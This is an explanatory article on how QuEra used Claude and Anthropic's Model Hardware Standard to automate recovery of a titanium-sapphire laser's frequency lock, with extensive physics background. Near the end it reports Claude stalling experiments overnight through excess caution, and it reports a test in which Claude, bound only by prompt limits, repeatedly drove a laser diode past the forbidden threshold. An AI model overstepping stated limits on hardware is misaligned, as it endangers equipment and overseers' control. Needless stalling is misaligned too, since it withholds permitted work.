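# How QuEra used Anthropic's Claude to automate the laser controls of a neutral-atom quantum computer

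## What QuEra announced, and why its computers depend on lasers

QuEra Computing is a Boston company that builds quantum computers out of single atoms. Lasers hold the atoms in place, carry out the computation and reveal the result, and for some of these jobs the laser's frequency has to be almost exactly right. On 27 August 2026, QuEra (2026) announced that Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, had written a program that returns a laser to its proper frequency after a disturbance shifts it. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 timed trials.

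On the same day, Anthropic gave selected partners trial access to the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) in a research preview. MHS is a specification that lets AI systems read and command physical devices within declared limits, and Claude had used it to operate QuEra's equipment. Anthropic began the standard with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. QuEra was one of many participants. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) also lists the drug company Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University and the robot maker Universal Robots.

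A laser is locked when a feedback circuit keeps measuring its frequency against a reference and correcting the error, much as cruise control holds a car at a set speed. A large enough disturbance breaks the lock. Someone then has to return the laser to the target frequency and check that it is there, a process called relocking or recovery. The computer is idle until this is done. QuEra's technical account of the project, *Holding the Light* (2026), describes how the one expert who knew the recovery sequence used to drive to the lab when a lock broke at night. QuEra already had automatic relocking for common disturbances, and the new project addressed rarer and more severe ones.

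### Who relocks the laser

Claude worked on the problem as an agent, a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. It used a testbed, a dedicated laser set-up in a working QuEra laboratory, separate from the machines that customers use. The agent tried recovery procedures on the real laser, read the instruments and revised its code, by day and overnight. QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed the steps and decided what would count as proof of success.

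The recovery controller, which relocks the laser, is a conventional program with fixed rules that an engineer can read line by line. It runs without an AI model, so the controller, not Claude, performed the 695 recoveries. QuEra has so far validated it on the testbed, and live machines are next. In the other half of the pilot, Claude adjusted the lock to make it quieter. QuEra notes that this tuning procedure still needs the AI.

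Much of the press coverage missed this distinction. OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* has an accurate headline, but the article credits Claude itself with restoring the lock 695 times. The headline of InternetUA's *ШІ налаштовує лазери квантового комп’ютера в десятки разів швидше за людину* (2026) means "AI tunes a quantum computer's lasers tens of times faster than a human". That speed is for recovery, not tuning, and the controller performs recovery with no AI running.

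Dexter (2026) makes a different mistake in the body of a Russian report, *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* ("AI has learned to tune a quantum computer, and does it much faster than a human"). Dexter correctly says that the controller runs without a language model, but also says that QuEra's engineers wrote it based on solutions the AI had found. According to QuEra, Claude designed, wrote and validated the controller. If engineers had written it, the pilot would be evidence that an AI can search for good procedures, a much smaller achievement than building working control software under review. QuEra's account is better to rely on, since Dexter's stated source is another news site.

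Some news coverage was accurate. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* explains that Claude did not stay in control of the laser, and that a pilot on one subsystem does not demonstrate a computer that maintains itself. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, also distinguishes building the automation from running the laser. The companies' own wording probably added to the confusion. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes the agent as controlling parts of the laser system "inside its quantum machines", whereas QuEra describes a dedicated testbed. "We're building quantum computers that fix themselves," Sergio Cantu, QuEra's vice president of quantum systems, said in the press release.

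### Computing with single atoms

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which also have two basic states but can be in a superposition, or combination, of both. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their joint state can't be fully described by describing each qubit separately. These effects could make feasible some calculations in chemistry, materials science and number theory that are too hard for ordinary computers. Engineers can build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light. Today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). That is too few for many of the algorithms that people most want to run.

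QuEra's qubits are neutral atoms, which have no electric charge. *Aquila*, a white paper by Wurtz, Liu and colleagues (2023), describes how QuEra's first cloud machine, also called Aquila, works. Its atoms are rubidium-87, and they float in a glass vacuum cell about two centimetres in size. All rubidium-87 atoms are identical, so a laser frequency that works for one works for all. The machine uses light of six wavelengths. A single run goes as follows.

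Laser beams first cool a thin rubidium vapour to some millionths of a degree above absolute zero by slowing its atoms. The beams' frequency is set slightly below the one the atoms absorb. When an atom flies towards a beam, the Doppler effect makes the light's frequency appear higher to it, within the range it absorbs, and each photon (the smallest unit of light) it absorbs gives it a small push backwards.

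Another laser forms the traps. A liquid-crystal device, similar to the one in a projector, shapes the laser's beam into hundreds of tight spots of light called optical tweezers. Each spot can hold one atom, because the light draws the atom towards the point of highest intensity. A trap catches an atom only about 60% of the time, so Aquila needs about 600 traps to assemble a square grid of 256 atoms. A camera records which traps are full, and movable tweezers then carry spare atoms from the edges to the gaps.

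The traps then switch off and the computation begins. Two lasers, with wavelengths of 420 and 1013 nanometres, shine on the atoms from opposite directions. An atom that absorbs one photon from each laser goes from its ground state, which has the lowest energy, to a Rydberg state, in which its outermost electron is highly excited and spreads over a large volume. In Aquila, the ground state represents 0 and the Rydberg state represents 1. At full laser strength, a pulse of about 0.2 microseconds takes an atom from one state to the other, and a pulse half as long leaves it in an equal superposition of the two.

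The computer also uses Rydberg states to entangle atoms. When two nearby atoms are both in the Rydberg state, their energy shifts by an amount that falls with the sixth power of the distance between them. In the white paper's units, the shift is 1,320 radians per microsecond at 4 micrometres and 0.32 at 16 micrometres, while the strongest laser drive on Aquila is 15.8. So if one of two atoms 4 micrometres apart is already excited, the other is too far out of tune with the laser to be excited as well. This effect is called the Rydberg blockade. A pulse on such a pair produces a single excitation that the two atoms share, which is an entangled state.

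The traps come back on for the readout. They recapture atoms in the ground state and push Rydberg atoms away. A final laser makes the remaining atoms glow, the camera takes a picture, and an empty site counts as a Rydberg atom. Then the machine loads a new array and starts again. The computation takes at most 4 microseconds, but Aquila completes fewer than ten runs a second because it has to load and sort the atoms each time.

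### QuEra's machines

QuEra grew out of laboratories at Harvard and MIT and still works with them. In 2025, a Harvard-led team with ties to the company kept a system of 3,000 neutral-atom qubits running continuously, according to Harvard Gazette's *Clearing significant hurdle to quantum computing* (2025). The system did not have to stop for reloading, which limits Aquila.

Aquila has 256 qubits, and anyone can rent time on it through Amazon Braket, Amazon's cloud service for quantum computing. QuEra says Aquila's uptime is above 99%. The machine is analog, so users program it by specifying where the atoms should sit and how the strength, frequency and phase of the laser drive should vary over time, rather than by writing a list of logical operations.

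Gemini is a 260-atom gate-model computer, according to the encyclopedia article *QuEra Computing Inc*. A gate-model computer runs a program as a series of separate operations, called gates. Neutral-atom computers of this type can keep each qubit in two low-energy states of an atom and excite the atom to the Rydberg state only during an entangling gate. Wurtz and colleagues put the qubit's lifetime in the low-energy states at about a second.

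Libra is not yet a product, but QuEra plans to offer it on Amazon Braket in 2028. *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Wheatley, 2026), published in June, describes the joint plan by QuEra and Amazon Web Services to build a fault-tolerant machine. Such a machine spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many atoms so that it can detect and correct errors as it runs. QuEra expects programs on a machine of Libra's class to run for hours or days. A laser that slips out of adjustment during such a run can spoil the result, whereas on Aquila it mostly causes delays.

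### What happens when the frequency is wrong

Light delivers energy in photons, and the energy of a photon is proportional to the frequency of the light. An atom can jump from one state to another only if the photons it absorbs supply the energy difference between the two, to within a narrow margin. For a simple two-state atom under a steady laser drive, the highest probability of finding it in the upper state is

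P = Ω² / (Ω² + Δ²)

Here Ω (the Rabi frequency) measures how strongly the laser drives the atom, and Δ (the detuning) is the difference between the light's frequency and the frequency the atom needs. At Δ = 0, the probability of the jump can reach 1. Aquila's maximum Ω corresponds to about 2.5 megahertz, so at a detuning of 2.5 megahertz the probability never exceeds one half. At 25 megahertz it stays below 1%, so the laser has almost no effect. That detuning is less than a ten-millionth of the 1013-nanometre laser's frequency.

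Smaller errors are harder to notice, because the atom still responds. A qubit in a superposition has a phase, which is like the hand of a clock, and the laser serves as the reference clock. If the laser is off by 10 kilohertz, the atom is almost as likely to jump, but over Aquila's longest run of 4 microseconds the two clocks drift apart by about 14 degrees. The run still finishes normally and the camera takes its picture, but the answer is slightly less reliable. Engineers can measure a constant offset like this and subtract it, but they can't do the same for random jitter, because it differs from run to run.

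How much a laser's frequency can drift depends on what the laser is used for. Tweezer light can drift the most, because its frequency is away from those the atom absorbs and a drift changes its pull on the atom very little. Cooling and imaging use a rubidium transition that absorbs light over a range of about 6 megahertz. That range is narrow enough that small errors still matter. Cooling beams are meant to be slightly below the atom's frequency, and they heat the atoms if they end up slightly above it.

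The Rydberg drive has by far the tightest requirement, and both of its lasers have to meet it because the atom responds to the sum of their frequencies. Wurtz and colleagues put the necessary stability at about 10 kilohertz, roughly one part in 100 billion. For the lasers that drive logical qubits, QuEra now gives ±1 kilohertz or better, a value it labels as illustrative. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the MHS pilots, reports that the laser in QuEra's project holds its frequency to about one part in a trillion. The last two figures roughly agree, since 1 kilohertz is about three parts in a trillion for an infrared laser near 1,000 nanometres.

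Some errors would remain even if the lasers were locked perfectly. On Aquila in 2023, the detuning varied by about 29 kilohertz from one run to the next, partly because the atoms' own motion shifts the laser frequency they experience. Atoms also decay out of the Rydberg state, and the camera sometimes misreads a site.

The atoms nonetheless provide an excellent test of a laser, at times better than the instruments around it. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes an experiment at the research institute JILA in which physicists used strontium atoms to measure the frequency noise of a very stable laser. The laser seemed to be running correctly, but the atoms showed an unexpected spike of noise because someone had accidentally switched off the device that protects the laser's reference from vibration.

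## How the laser is held on frequency, and how the lock is lost

QuEra's pilot used an infrared titanium-sapphire laser, a type that neutral-atom laboratories often use to excite atoms to Rydberg states. In two Harvard-led experiments, reported in *Quantum Phases of Matter on a 256-Atom Programmable Quantum Simulator* (2020) and *High-fidelity parallel entangling gates on a neutral atom quantum computer* (2023), a laser of this type produced light at 840 nanometres. A second stage doubled the light's frequency, halving its wavelength to 420 nanometres, one of the two wavelengths that excite Aquila's atoms.

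Diode lasers, which are built around a semiconductor chip, are smaller and cheaper, but their frequency has more rapid jitter. The Harvard researchers had to filter the light from their 1013-nanometre diode laser, but used the titanium-sapphire light unfiltered. In *Laser Systems for High Fidelity Control and Entanglement of Neutral Atomic Qubits*, Picken, Despard and colleagues (2023) also recommend titanium-sapphire lasers for their low noise. Most of these researchers work for M Squared, which sells such lasers, but the Harvard group's experience supports their recommendation.

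### Choosing one frequency out of many

The laser contains a sapphire crystal with titanium ions in it. The crystal absorbs energy from a green pump laser and amplifies red and infrared light. *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors* (2020), a thesis that describes M Squared's SolsTiS model, gives the range of wavelengths as 670 to 990 nanometres. Mirrors send the light round a closed ring, and it passes through the crystal on every lap.

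Light builds up in the ring only at frequencies where a whole number of waves fits into one lap, so that each lap reinforces the one before. At other frequencies the laps cancel each other out. The frequencies that fit are called the ring's modes, and they are evenly spaced by the speed of light divided by the length of a lap. A French thesis, *Etude du couplage optomecanique dans une cavite de grande finesse*, describes a home-built titanium-sapphire laser with a lap of 1.6 metres, which puts the modes 187 megahertz apart. The crystal amplifies a range about 145 terahertz wide, so more than 700,000 modes fall within that range, and the laser has to run on just one of them.

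The coarsest control is the birefringent filter, a set of crystal plates inside the ring. The plates change the polarization of the light (the direction in which its electric field oscillates) by an amount that depends on the wavelength. Light that comes out with the wrong polarization loses power on the rest of its lap. Paschotta explains in *Birefringent Tuners* that the laser then runs close to a wavelength at which the loss is lowest. A motor rotates the plates to move that wavelength across the laser crystal's range. With this filter alone, the light still covers up to 20 gigahertz, according to M Squared's data sheet, *ULTRA NARROW LINEWIDTH LASER SolsTiS 500 R*. That is about a hundred modes of the French ring.

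The etalon, which is more selective than the filter, consists of two parallel reflecting surfaces and passes light well only at evenly spaced frequencies. The thicker of the French laser's two etalons has surfaces 8 millimetres apart and transmission peaks 19 gigahertz apart. Tilting an etalon shifts its peaks up or down in frequency. With both the filter and an etalon, the SolsTiS's light covers less than 5 megahertz, which means a single mode is running.

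The etalon's peak has to stay centred on that mode as the mode drifts. *Laser Stabilization for Manipulation of 40Ca+ Ions* (Cui, 2023) describes how the SolsTiS does this. A circuit wobbles the etalon slightly, 19,400 times a second. If the peak is off-centre, the laser's brightness varies in step with the wobble, and the circuit adjusts the etalon until that variation disappears. In normal operation, this prevents the laser from jumping to another mode. However, the circuit centres the etalon on whichever mode is running, even if it is the wrong one.

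The last kind of control changes the length of the ring. One of the mirrors sits on a piezo, a ceramic that expands slightly under voltage. Moving the mirror shifts the frequency of the running mode smoothly up or down. In a 1.6-metre ring with 800-nanometre light, one extra nanometre of path lowers the frequency by about 230 kilohertz.

Piezos with a long travel are slow, so many lasers also have a faster one with a shorter travel. QuEra describes a single piezo layer. Scott (2025), in *Qubit Control with a Quadrupole-transition in Cs Atoms*, describes the SolsTiS lasers of a neutral-atom computer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which have two piezos and an electro-optic modulator. The modulator is a crystal whose refractive index changes with voltage, so it can change the optical length of the ring without moving anything. The figures below for the piezos and the modulator are Scott's,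 and the others come from the data sheet, Cui and the French thesis.

| Control | What it changes | Typical range | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birefringent filter | The broad region of wavelengths in which the laser runs | About 700 to 1,000 nm | Slow, motor-driven |
| Etalon | Which mode of the ring runs | Peaks 19 GHz apart in the French laser | Wobble at 19.4 kHz in the SolsTiS |
| Slow piezo | Length of the ring | More than 1 GHz | Below 50 Hz |
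| Fast piezo | Length of the ring | 100 MHz | Up to 100 kHz |
| Electro-optic modulator | Optical length of the ring | Very small | Up to 10 MHz |

### How steady the laser has to be

Light with a wavelength of 800 nanometres oscillates at about 375 terahertz, or 375 trillion times a second. At that wavelength, QuEra's illustrative tolerance of 1 kilohertz, or about 3 parts in a trillion, is 2 billionths of a nanometre. (QuEra's own conversion is one billionth, which is close enough for an illustration.)

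The ring's length, 1.6 metres, has to be just as steady. If it changes by more than about 4 trillionths of a metre, which is less than a twentieth of the width of a hydrogen atom, the frequency goes out of tolerance.

No ring is that stable on its own. In Cui's laboratory, opening or closing a door changed the air pressure by about half a millibar and moved a diode laser by 40 megahertz, 40,000 times QuEra's tolerance. Ordinary overnight changes in air pressure moved it by more than 100 megahertz. A well-built titanium-sapphire laser may drift less than this, but it still needs to be locked to a more stable reference.

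### The reference cavity

That steadier object is a reference cavity, a pair of mirrors facing each other at a fixed distance. Light builds up between them only if a whole number of half-wavelengths fits into the gap. The frequencies at which this happens, the cavity's resonances, are therefore evenly spaced:

spacing = c / 2L

Here c is the speed of light and L is the distance between the mirrors. For a 10-centimetre cavity, the spacing is 1.5 gigahertz. At 800 nanometres, 250,000 half-wavelengths fit into such a cavity. The next resonance up has 250,001, and its frequency is 1.5 gigahertz higher.

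Each resonance is very narrow because the mirrors reflect almost all the light, which bounces back and forth many thousands of times. A cavity's finesse is the spacing of its resonances divided by their width. The cavity in the Harvard experiments had a finesse of 30,000 at 840 nanometres and a spacing of 1.5 gigahertz, so each resonance was about 50 kilohertz wide. A lock can hold the laser to a small fraction of that width.

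The cavity is useful only if its length stays constant. For the resonances of a 10-centimetre cavity to stay within 1 kilohertz, the distance between the mirrors can't change by more than about 0.3 trillionths of a metre. *Optical techniques for Rydberg physics in lattice geometries* (2015) lists the usual precautions. The mirrors sit on a material that barely expands with heat, inside a vacuum chamber with temperature control and supports that are insensitive to vibration. The best temperature is the one at which the material's expansion passes through zero. M Squared's laser also has a small reference cavity, but its frequency drifts by about 50 megahertz an hour for each degree of temperature change. That drift would be too large for a Rydberg drive, although it was acceptable for the experiments in *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors*, which kept the laser far from the frequencies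 that atoms absorb.

A resonance is unlikely to fall exactly at the frequency the atoms need, and a rigid cavity can't be adjusted to move it. Laboratories therefore use a modulator to shift the light by a known amount. In *Electric field control for experiments with atoms in Rydberg states* (2024), the modulator can shift the light up or down by 20 to 730 megahertz. The resonances are 1.5 gigahertz apart, so every frequency is within 750 megahertz of one, and the modulator can reach nearly all of them.

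### From a frequency error to a correction

The feedback needs a signal that gives both the size and the direction of the frequency error. The brightness of the light coming through the cavity doesn't show the direction, because it falls in the same way whether the laser's frequency is too high or too low. The Pound-Drever-Hall technique provides both, and *A medium-finesse optical cavity for the stabilization of Rydberg lasers* (2017) calls it the most common method. QuEra's account doesn't name its method, but the Wisconsin lasers and M Squared's own cavity-locked systems belong to the same family, and Scott uses Pound-Drever-Hall. Cui describes the technique as follows.

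1. A modulator adds a rapid, regular wobble to the phase of a small sample of the laser light, for instance 25 million times a second. The sample then contains the laser's own frequency, called the carrier, and two weaker sidebands 25 megahertz above and below it.
2. The sample hits the front mirror of the cavity. The sidebands are far from any resonance, so they bounce straight back. The carrier is close to a resonance, so part of it enters the cavity, circulates there and leaks back out.
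3. All the returning light lands on a photodiode, a fast light detector. The leaked light shifts the phase of the returning carrier in one direction if the laser is above the resonance and in the other if it is below. Interference with the sidebands turns this shift into a variation in brightness at 25 megahertz.
4. An electronic mixer compares that variation with the original wobble and produces a voltage. The voltage is zero on resonance, positive on one side and negative on the other.

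Close to the resonance, the voltage is nearly proportional to the error. For a resonance 50 kilohertz wide, this holds for about 8 kilohertz on each side. Further out, the voltage is weaker but keeps the correct sign until the error reaches the wobble frequency. The feedback can therefore pull in a laser from up to 25 megahertz away, a range physicists call the capture range. Beyond that range, the feedback has no useful signal.

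*A simple digital system for tuning and long-term frequency stabilisation* (2014) describes another method, which locks a titanium-sapphire laser to the slope of a resonance. The brightness rises when the frequency drifts one way and falls when it drifts the other. This method needs less equipment, but a flicker in the laser's power looks like a change of frequency.

The servo loop sends the error voltage back to the laser. This feedback reduces a disturbance to 1/(1 + G) of its original size, where G is the loop gain, a measure of the feedback's strength. With a gain of 1,000, a disturbance that would have moved the unlocked laser's frequency by 1 megahertz moves the locked laser's by about 1 kilohertz. The gain is high for slow disturbances and falls for faster ones, partly because the signal takes time to travel round the loop.

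The corrections have to be divided by speed. In the Wisconsin lasers, the modulator corrects the fastest jitter and the fast piezo handles most of the rest. But temperature, pressure and humidity keep pushing the laser's frequency in one direction, which would drive the fast piezo to the end of its travel in about five minutes. The slow piezo corrects this drift so that the fast one can stay near the middle of its range. In one of the Wisconsin systems, the slow loop reads the voltage on the fast piezo rather than the laser's frequency, and moves the slow piezo until that voltage returns to zero. Cui's group adopted much the same arrangement because the two loops had been working against each other.

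The result can be better than QuEra's illustrative figure requires. Picken and colleagues locked two lasers to the same cavity block, along separate axes, and compared their light for 370 microseconds. The measured linewidth, the spread of frequencies in the light, was about 10 hertz. This shows how closely a laser can follow its reference when the lock is working, but the measurement can't detect slow movements of the block because they would shift both lasers together.

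### How a lock is lost

According to QuEra, a blocked beam, mechanical vibration, electrical noise that upsets the tuning configuration, and small or large frequency hops can all break the lock. Recovery depends mainly on whether the laser is still running at the right wavelength afterwards.

Blocking the beam usually doesn't change the laser's wavelength. If a hand or a loose cable interrupts the light on its way to the cavity, the error signal vanishes but the laser keeps running. The feedback circuit adds up past errors, and without a real signal it can drive the mirror to the end of its travel. When the light returns, the laser is still on the same mode of the ring, but it may be outside the capture range. Slowly moving the mirror back and forth until the resonance reappears is enough to relock the laser.

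Vibration shakes the mirrors and changes the length of the ring faster than the loop can correct. If someone drops a wrench in the laboratory, to use Scott's example, the laser may jitter and settle again within a few milliseconds, or it may fall out of lock. Even a very quiet sound can do this at the wrong pitch, so Scott suggests playing a faint tone from a phone app to find the frequencies at which a lock is weakest. A laser can be tuned to stay locked when a wrench is dropped, but Scott warns that those settings are unlikely to give the light with the least noise.

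The effect of electrical noise depends on where it enters. A false voltage on the mirror's piezo moves the frequency by some megahertz, much as a vibration would. Noise in the error signal makes the loop correct an error that isn't there. Noise in the etalon's control can shift the etalon's peak onto another mode, which changes the wavelength.

The remaining fault, a mode hop, always changes the wavelength. QuEra doesn't say how large its "small" and "large" hops are, but the French laser gives an idea of the scale. At a wavelength of 800 nanometres, a jump to the neighbouring mode of its ring is 187 megahertz, or 0.0004 nanometres. A jump to the next peak is 19 gigahertz (0.04 nanometres) for its thick etalon and 150 gigahertz (about 0.3 nanometres) for its other etalon. A jump between two wavelengths that a birefringent filter favours can be larger still. All of these jumps are far outside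 a capture range of 25 megahertz.

A hop happens when another mode has less loss than the running one. Changes in temperature and pressure can cause this by altering the length of the ring and the positions of the filters' peaks, until the peaks are too far from the running mode. The Wisconsin laser at 1,040 nanometres hops more readily than its partner at 918, because the crystal amplifies light at 1,040 nanometres little more than a tenth as much as at 800. Poor alignment of the pump laser also makes the SolsTiS less stable. Manufacturers try to design the ring to prevent hops, and MKS's *CW Tunable Lasers Brochure* advertises a model with two etalons for this purpose.

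### Why a mode hop doesn't undo itself

An operator often can't undo a hop by putting every control back where it was, because the laser's frequency depends on its history as well as its settings.

The mode that is running uses up most of the energy stored in the crystal, which leaves too little amplification for any other mode to start. A competitor can take over only when the filters favour it by a clear margin. Suppose that a laser on mode A jumps to mode B when a coarse control is turned up past 60 on its dial. Mode B now has the advantage of already running, so the laser doesn't jump back at 60. It might stay on B until the control falls below 40. At 50, where the control started, both modes are stable, and the laser stays on whichever one it was already using. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the standard one.)

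After the laser hops to a new mode, the etalon's circuit centres the etalon on that mode, as it did on the old one. The new mode then has the lowest loss, which makes the hop more persistent.

QuEra compares this to a ball on a see-saw with dips in its surface. Tipping the see-saw far enough rolls the ball into the next dip, and the ball stays there when the see-saw is level again. The fine controls can't bring the laser back. Moving the piezo mirror shifts the running mode's frequency by up to about a gigahertz, but the laser stays on that mode, and the target may be 19 gigahertz away or more.

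### A lock at the wrong frequency

A laser in the wrong mode can also lock. The cavity has a resonance every 1.5 gigahertz, and the error signal has the same shape near each one. Whatever frequency the laser is at, a short scan of the mirror will probably bring it to a resonance, and the feedback will then hold it there. The error voltage is close to zero, light comes through the cavity, and the lock may be as quiet and stable as before.

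However, at Aquila's maximum drive strength, a frequency error of 1.5 gigahertz reduces the highest probability of exciting an atom to less than three in a million.

A laser can end up in a wrong lock without hopping to another mode of its own ring. A jolt can push it from one cavity resonance to the next, and the cavity also has resonances for light with different beam patterns. The Wisconsin laser at 1,040 nanometres normally locks in one striped pattern and often jumps to a neighbouring one. The jump doesn't necessarily dim the light coming through the cavity, and Scott notes that it may even brighten it slightly, so a monitor that only checks for transmitted light would report a good lock.

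The remedy is a wavemeter, which measures the wavelength directly. Scott's inexpensive model can distinguish frequencies 100 megahertz apart, which is 100,000 times too coarse to hold a laser within 1 kilohertz, but it easily detects a jump of 1.5 gigahertz. The wavemeter shows which resonance the laser is on, and the cavity then fixes the frequency within that resonance.

Wavemeter readings drift as the temperature and pressure change. The Wisconsin group corrects for this by using the locked laser as a standard. While the lock is good, the software keeps saving the current reading as the target. This works because the cavity drifts far less than the wavemeter. The first lock has to be right, because if the laser were in the wrong mode when the software saved the reading, every later check would confirm the wrong frequency. As a further check, the Wisconsin system has a camera that images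 the beam pattern coming out of the cavity.

### Bringing the laser back by hand

For a mode hop, QuEra's experts sweep a coarse control past the point at which the laser jumps, ease it back quickly to catch the target mode, and then check the absolute wavelength. Scott describes the other steps needed to relock a similar laser. Put together, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Switch off the feedback and clear the corrections that it has accumulated. Otherwise they may push the laser away again as soon as the feedback is back on.
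2. Read the wavemeter. If the wavelength is still right, leave the coarse controls alone and go on to scanning the mirror.
3. If it is wrong, sweep the coarse control beyond the threshold until the laser leaves the wrong mode. In the invented example above, that means turning the dial below 40, not just back to 50.
4. Ease the control back promptly, before the laser jumps past the target into yet another mode, and leave it where the target mode is stable.
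5. Scan the piezo mirror until light comes through the cavity at the right wavelength. The scan has to be slow, because moving the SolsTiS's slow piezo too fast can unlock the etalon.
6. Switch on the fast feedback, check that it holds, and only then switch on the slow feedback. First attempts often fail, in which case the scan starts again.
7. Check the wavemeter once more before declaring success.

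The difficult part is judging how far to sweep and when to ease back. The thresholds depend on which mode the laser is in, and they shift as the laser warms up or its alignment changes. A setting that worked last month may overshoot today.

QuEra says an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to recover the lock. It doesn't say how many recoveries it timed, so the figure is best read as an estimate from experience. The figure includes only the time spent working at the laser, not the expert's drive to the lab at night.

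Laboratories had automated the simpler cases before QuEra's pilot. The Wisconsin group wrote a program that kept its Rydberg lasers running overnight. The program monitors the wavemeter, the camera and the cavity's transmitted light. When it detects a problem, it clears the accumulated corrections and scans the mirror until it finds the right resonance. Scott names mode hops as one of the program's main limitations. The group could tolerate this limitation because the SolsTiS seldom hops if its pump laser is well aligned, but Scott expects a laser that hops whenever it unlocks to need a more complicated search.

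## Connecting an AI agent to the laser within safe limits

QuEra wanted Claude to experiment on a real laser to work out how to recover from mode hops. Claude needed a way to read the instruments and move the controls, and QuEra needed some assurance that a bad command wouldn't damage the equipment. Anthropic designed MHS to provide both.

### How MHS describes a device

A wavemeter, a laser controller and a camera usually come from different manufacturers, each with its own software, and someone has to write programs to connect them. Anthropic says writing these programs typically takes weeks or months, and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes.

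The central part of MHS is the driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Manufacturers ordinarily choose their own driver commands, but MHS drivers all use the same small set, including "read", which returns a value like a temperature or a wavelength, and "write", which sets one. The driver also describes the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find out what equipment is there without a custom program for each instrument.

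An agent needs to know more than a machine's commands to use it sensibly. A driver's code might show that a robot arm accepts a certain angle, but not how much the arm weighs, which matters for moving it safely. People usually keep such facts in paper manuals or in their heads. With MHS, people write these facts into the driver as tags, which are notes in ordinary language, or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then uses the tags to generate a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent can change and which safety limits apply.

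noze traces MHS to an idea of Arco Bast, who works in a laboratory at Janelia. The idea was to keep the current state of every device in a single table in the computer's memory, which any program can read. Virginie Ruetten, another Janelia scientist, used this for a microscope that had needed seven vendors' programs, started in a fixed order. Adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes.

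Standard commands for laboratory instruments existed before MHS. SiLA 2, a standard for laboratory automation, has existed since 2018, and its developers still maintain it. It formally defines what instruments can do and has software libraries in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. According to noze, the main difference is that MHS device descriptions are written for a language model to read and include physical constraints and safety limits. The two could probably work together, since MHS is supposed to work with any device that has a programmable interface.

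### Three ways to send a command

An agent can control an MHS device in three ways:

- **Model Context Protocol (MCP).** Language models use this protocol to call outside tools. The agent picks a command, fills in the values and waits for the reply. R&D World, a trade magazine, suggests thinking of MHS as the hardware counterpart of MCP.
- **Command line.** The agent types text commands, as a person would in a terminal window.
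- **Code files.** The agent writes a program that sends the commands, and the program then runs on its own.

MCP and the command line suit exploration, because the agent can think about each result before it does anything else. But thinking takes time. Suppose the model needs three seconds per step. A scan of the piezo mirror with 200 positions would take ten minutes, while a program that needs a hundredth of a second per position would finish in two seconds. (These timings are invented.)

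Some jobs can fail if the agent is too slow. For example, an agent that paused to think between sweeping a coarse control and easing it back could miss the target mode every time. A code file can make both movements without a pause.

Even a code file is too slow to replace the servo loop, which corrects the laser within microseconds, so QuEra left that loop in place. The code Claude wrote supervises the loop and steps in when the lock fails.

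Anthropic describes a simpler case in which an agent experimented first and then wrote code. Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had determined the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a deterministic script, one that follows fixed rules, so that a single command could align the laser. Claude's work on QuEra's recovery program followed the same pattern.

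### One command, from the agent to the etalon and back

QuEra hasn't published its driver, so the example below uses invented commands, settings and limits. Suppose the laser has hopped and the wavemeter shows an error of 0.04 nanometres, which would be one peak of the French laser's thick etalon. The agent decides to tilt the etalon.

1. The agent finds the laser among the devices on the network and reads its reference file. The etalon's setting runs from 0 to 100, but the agent may only use 20 to 80. No single move may exceed 5, and the etalon may move only while the fast feedback is off.
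2. The agent reads the present setting, which is 50, and switches off the fast feedback.
3. It sends a write command to set the etalon to 54.
4. The driver checks the command. The new setting is in the allowed range, the move is small enough, the feedback is off and nobody has pressed the emergency stop, so the driver accepts it.
5. The driver translates the command into the manufacturer's own format, and the laser's electronics tilt the etalon.
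6. The driver reads the setting again and reports 54 to the agent.
7. The agent reads the wavemeter to see whether the laser has changed mode, and then chooses its next move.

If the agent had asked for 90, the driver would have refused at step 4 and the etalon wouldn't have moved.

Step 7 is necessary because the etalon can move exactly as instructed while the laser stays in the wrong mode.

In a code file, steps 2 to 7 would run in a loop. Anthropic describes code files as chains of driver commands, so the driver should apply the same limits on every pass.

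### The testbed

QuEra began using MHS in the spring of 2026. The testbed contained roughly $0.7 million of precision hardware, which Claude could operate within limits set by QuEra's staff. QuEra put the testbed in a room with ordinary foot traffic so that people walking by and other everyday disturbances would cause unplanned faults.

QuEra considers the physical testbed the biggest reason the pilot worked. A simulated laser would have been cheaper to break, but it would have failed only in the ways its programmers thought of.

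Some of the work ran overnight without supervision, so the engineers who reviewed the agent's steps can't have approved each command as it happened. During those hours, the equipment's safety depended on the limits and on Claude's own caution.

Claude was sometimes too cautious. According to noze, it often stopped for a person's approval before actions it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. QuEra's team said that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". That seems right for a first trial on expensive equipment, but a laboratory can't count on a model to be cautious about the actions that require it.

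### Limits that exist only in the prompt

The easiest way to give an agent a limit is to write it in the prompt. In 2026, an experimental physicist tested how well this works with Claude Opus 4.5 and a laser diode from a $7 ten-pack. Claude could set the diode's power supply and read its brightness from an optical power meter.

A laser diode glows weakly at low current and starts to lase, or produce a laser beam, above a threshold current, which was around 12 milliamps for this diode. Claude had to estimate the threshold, or a safe lower bound for it, without making the diode lase. The physicist counts 13 runs with eight versions of the prompt, although the results tables list 14 runs.

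The diode lased in 11 of the 14 listed runs, and in two others only an accident prevented it from lasing. One of those two runs had the strongest warning, written in capital letters, and gave Claude permission to give up on the estimate. In that run, Claude left the voltage at zero, so almost no light came out, and then raised the current setting to 2.2 amps without working out why the brightness wasn't changing.

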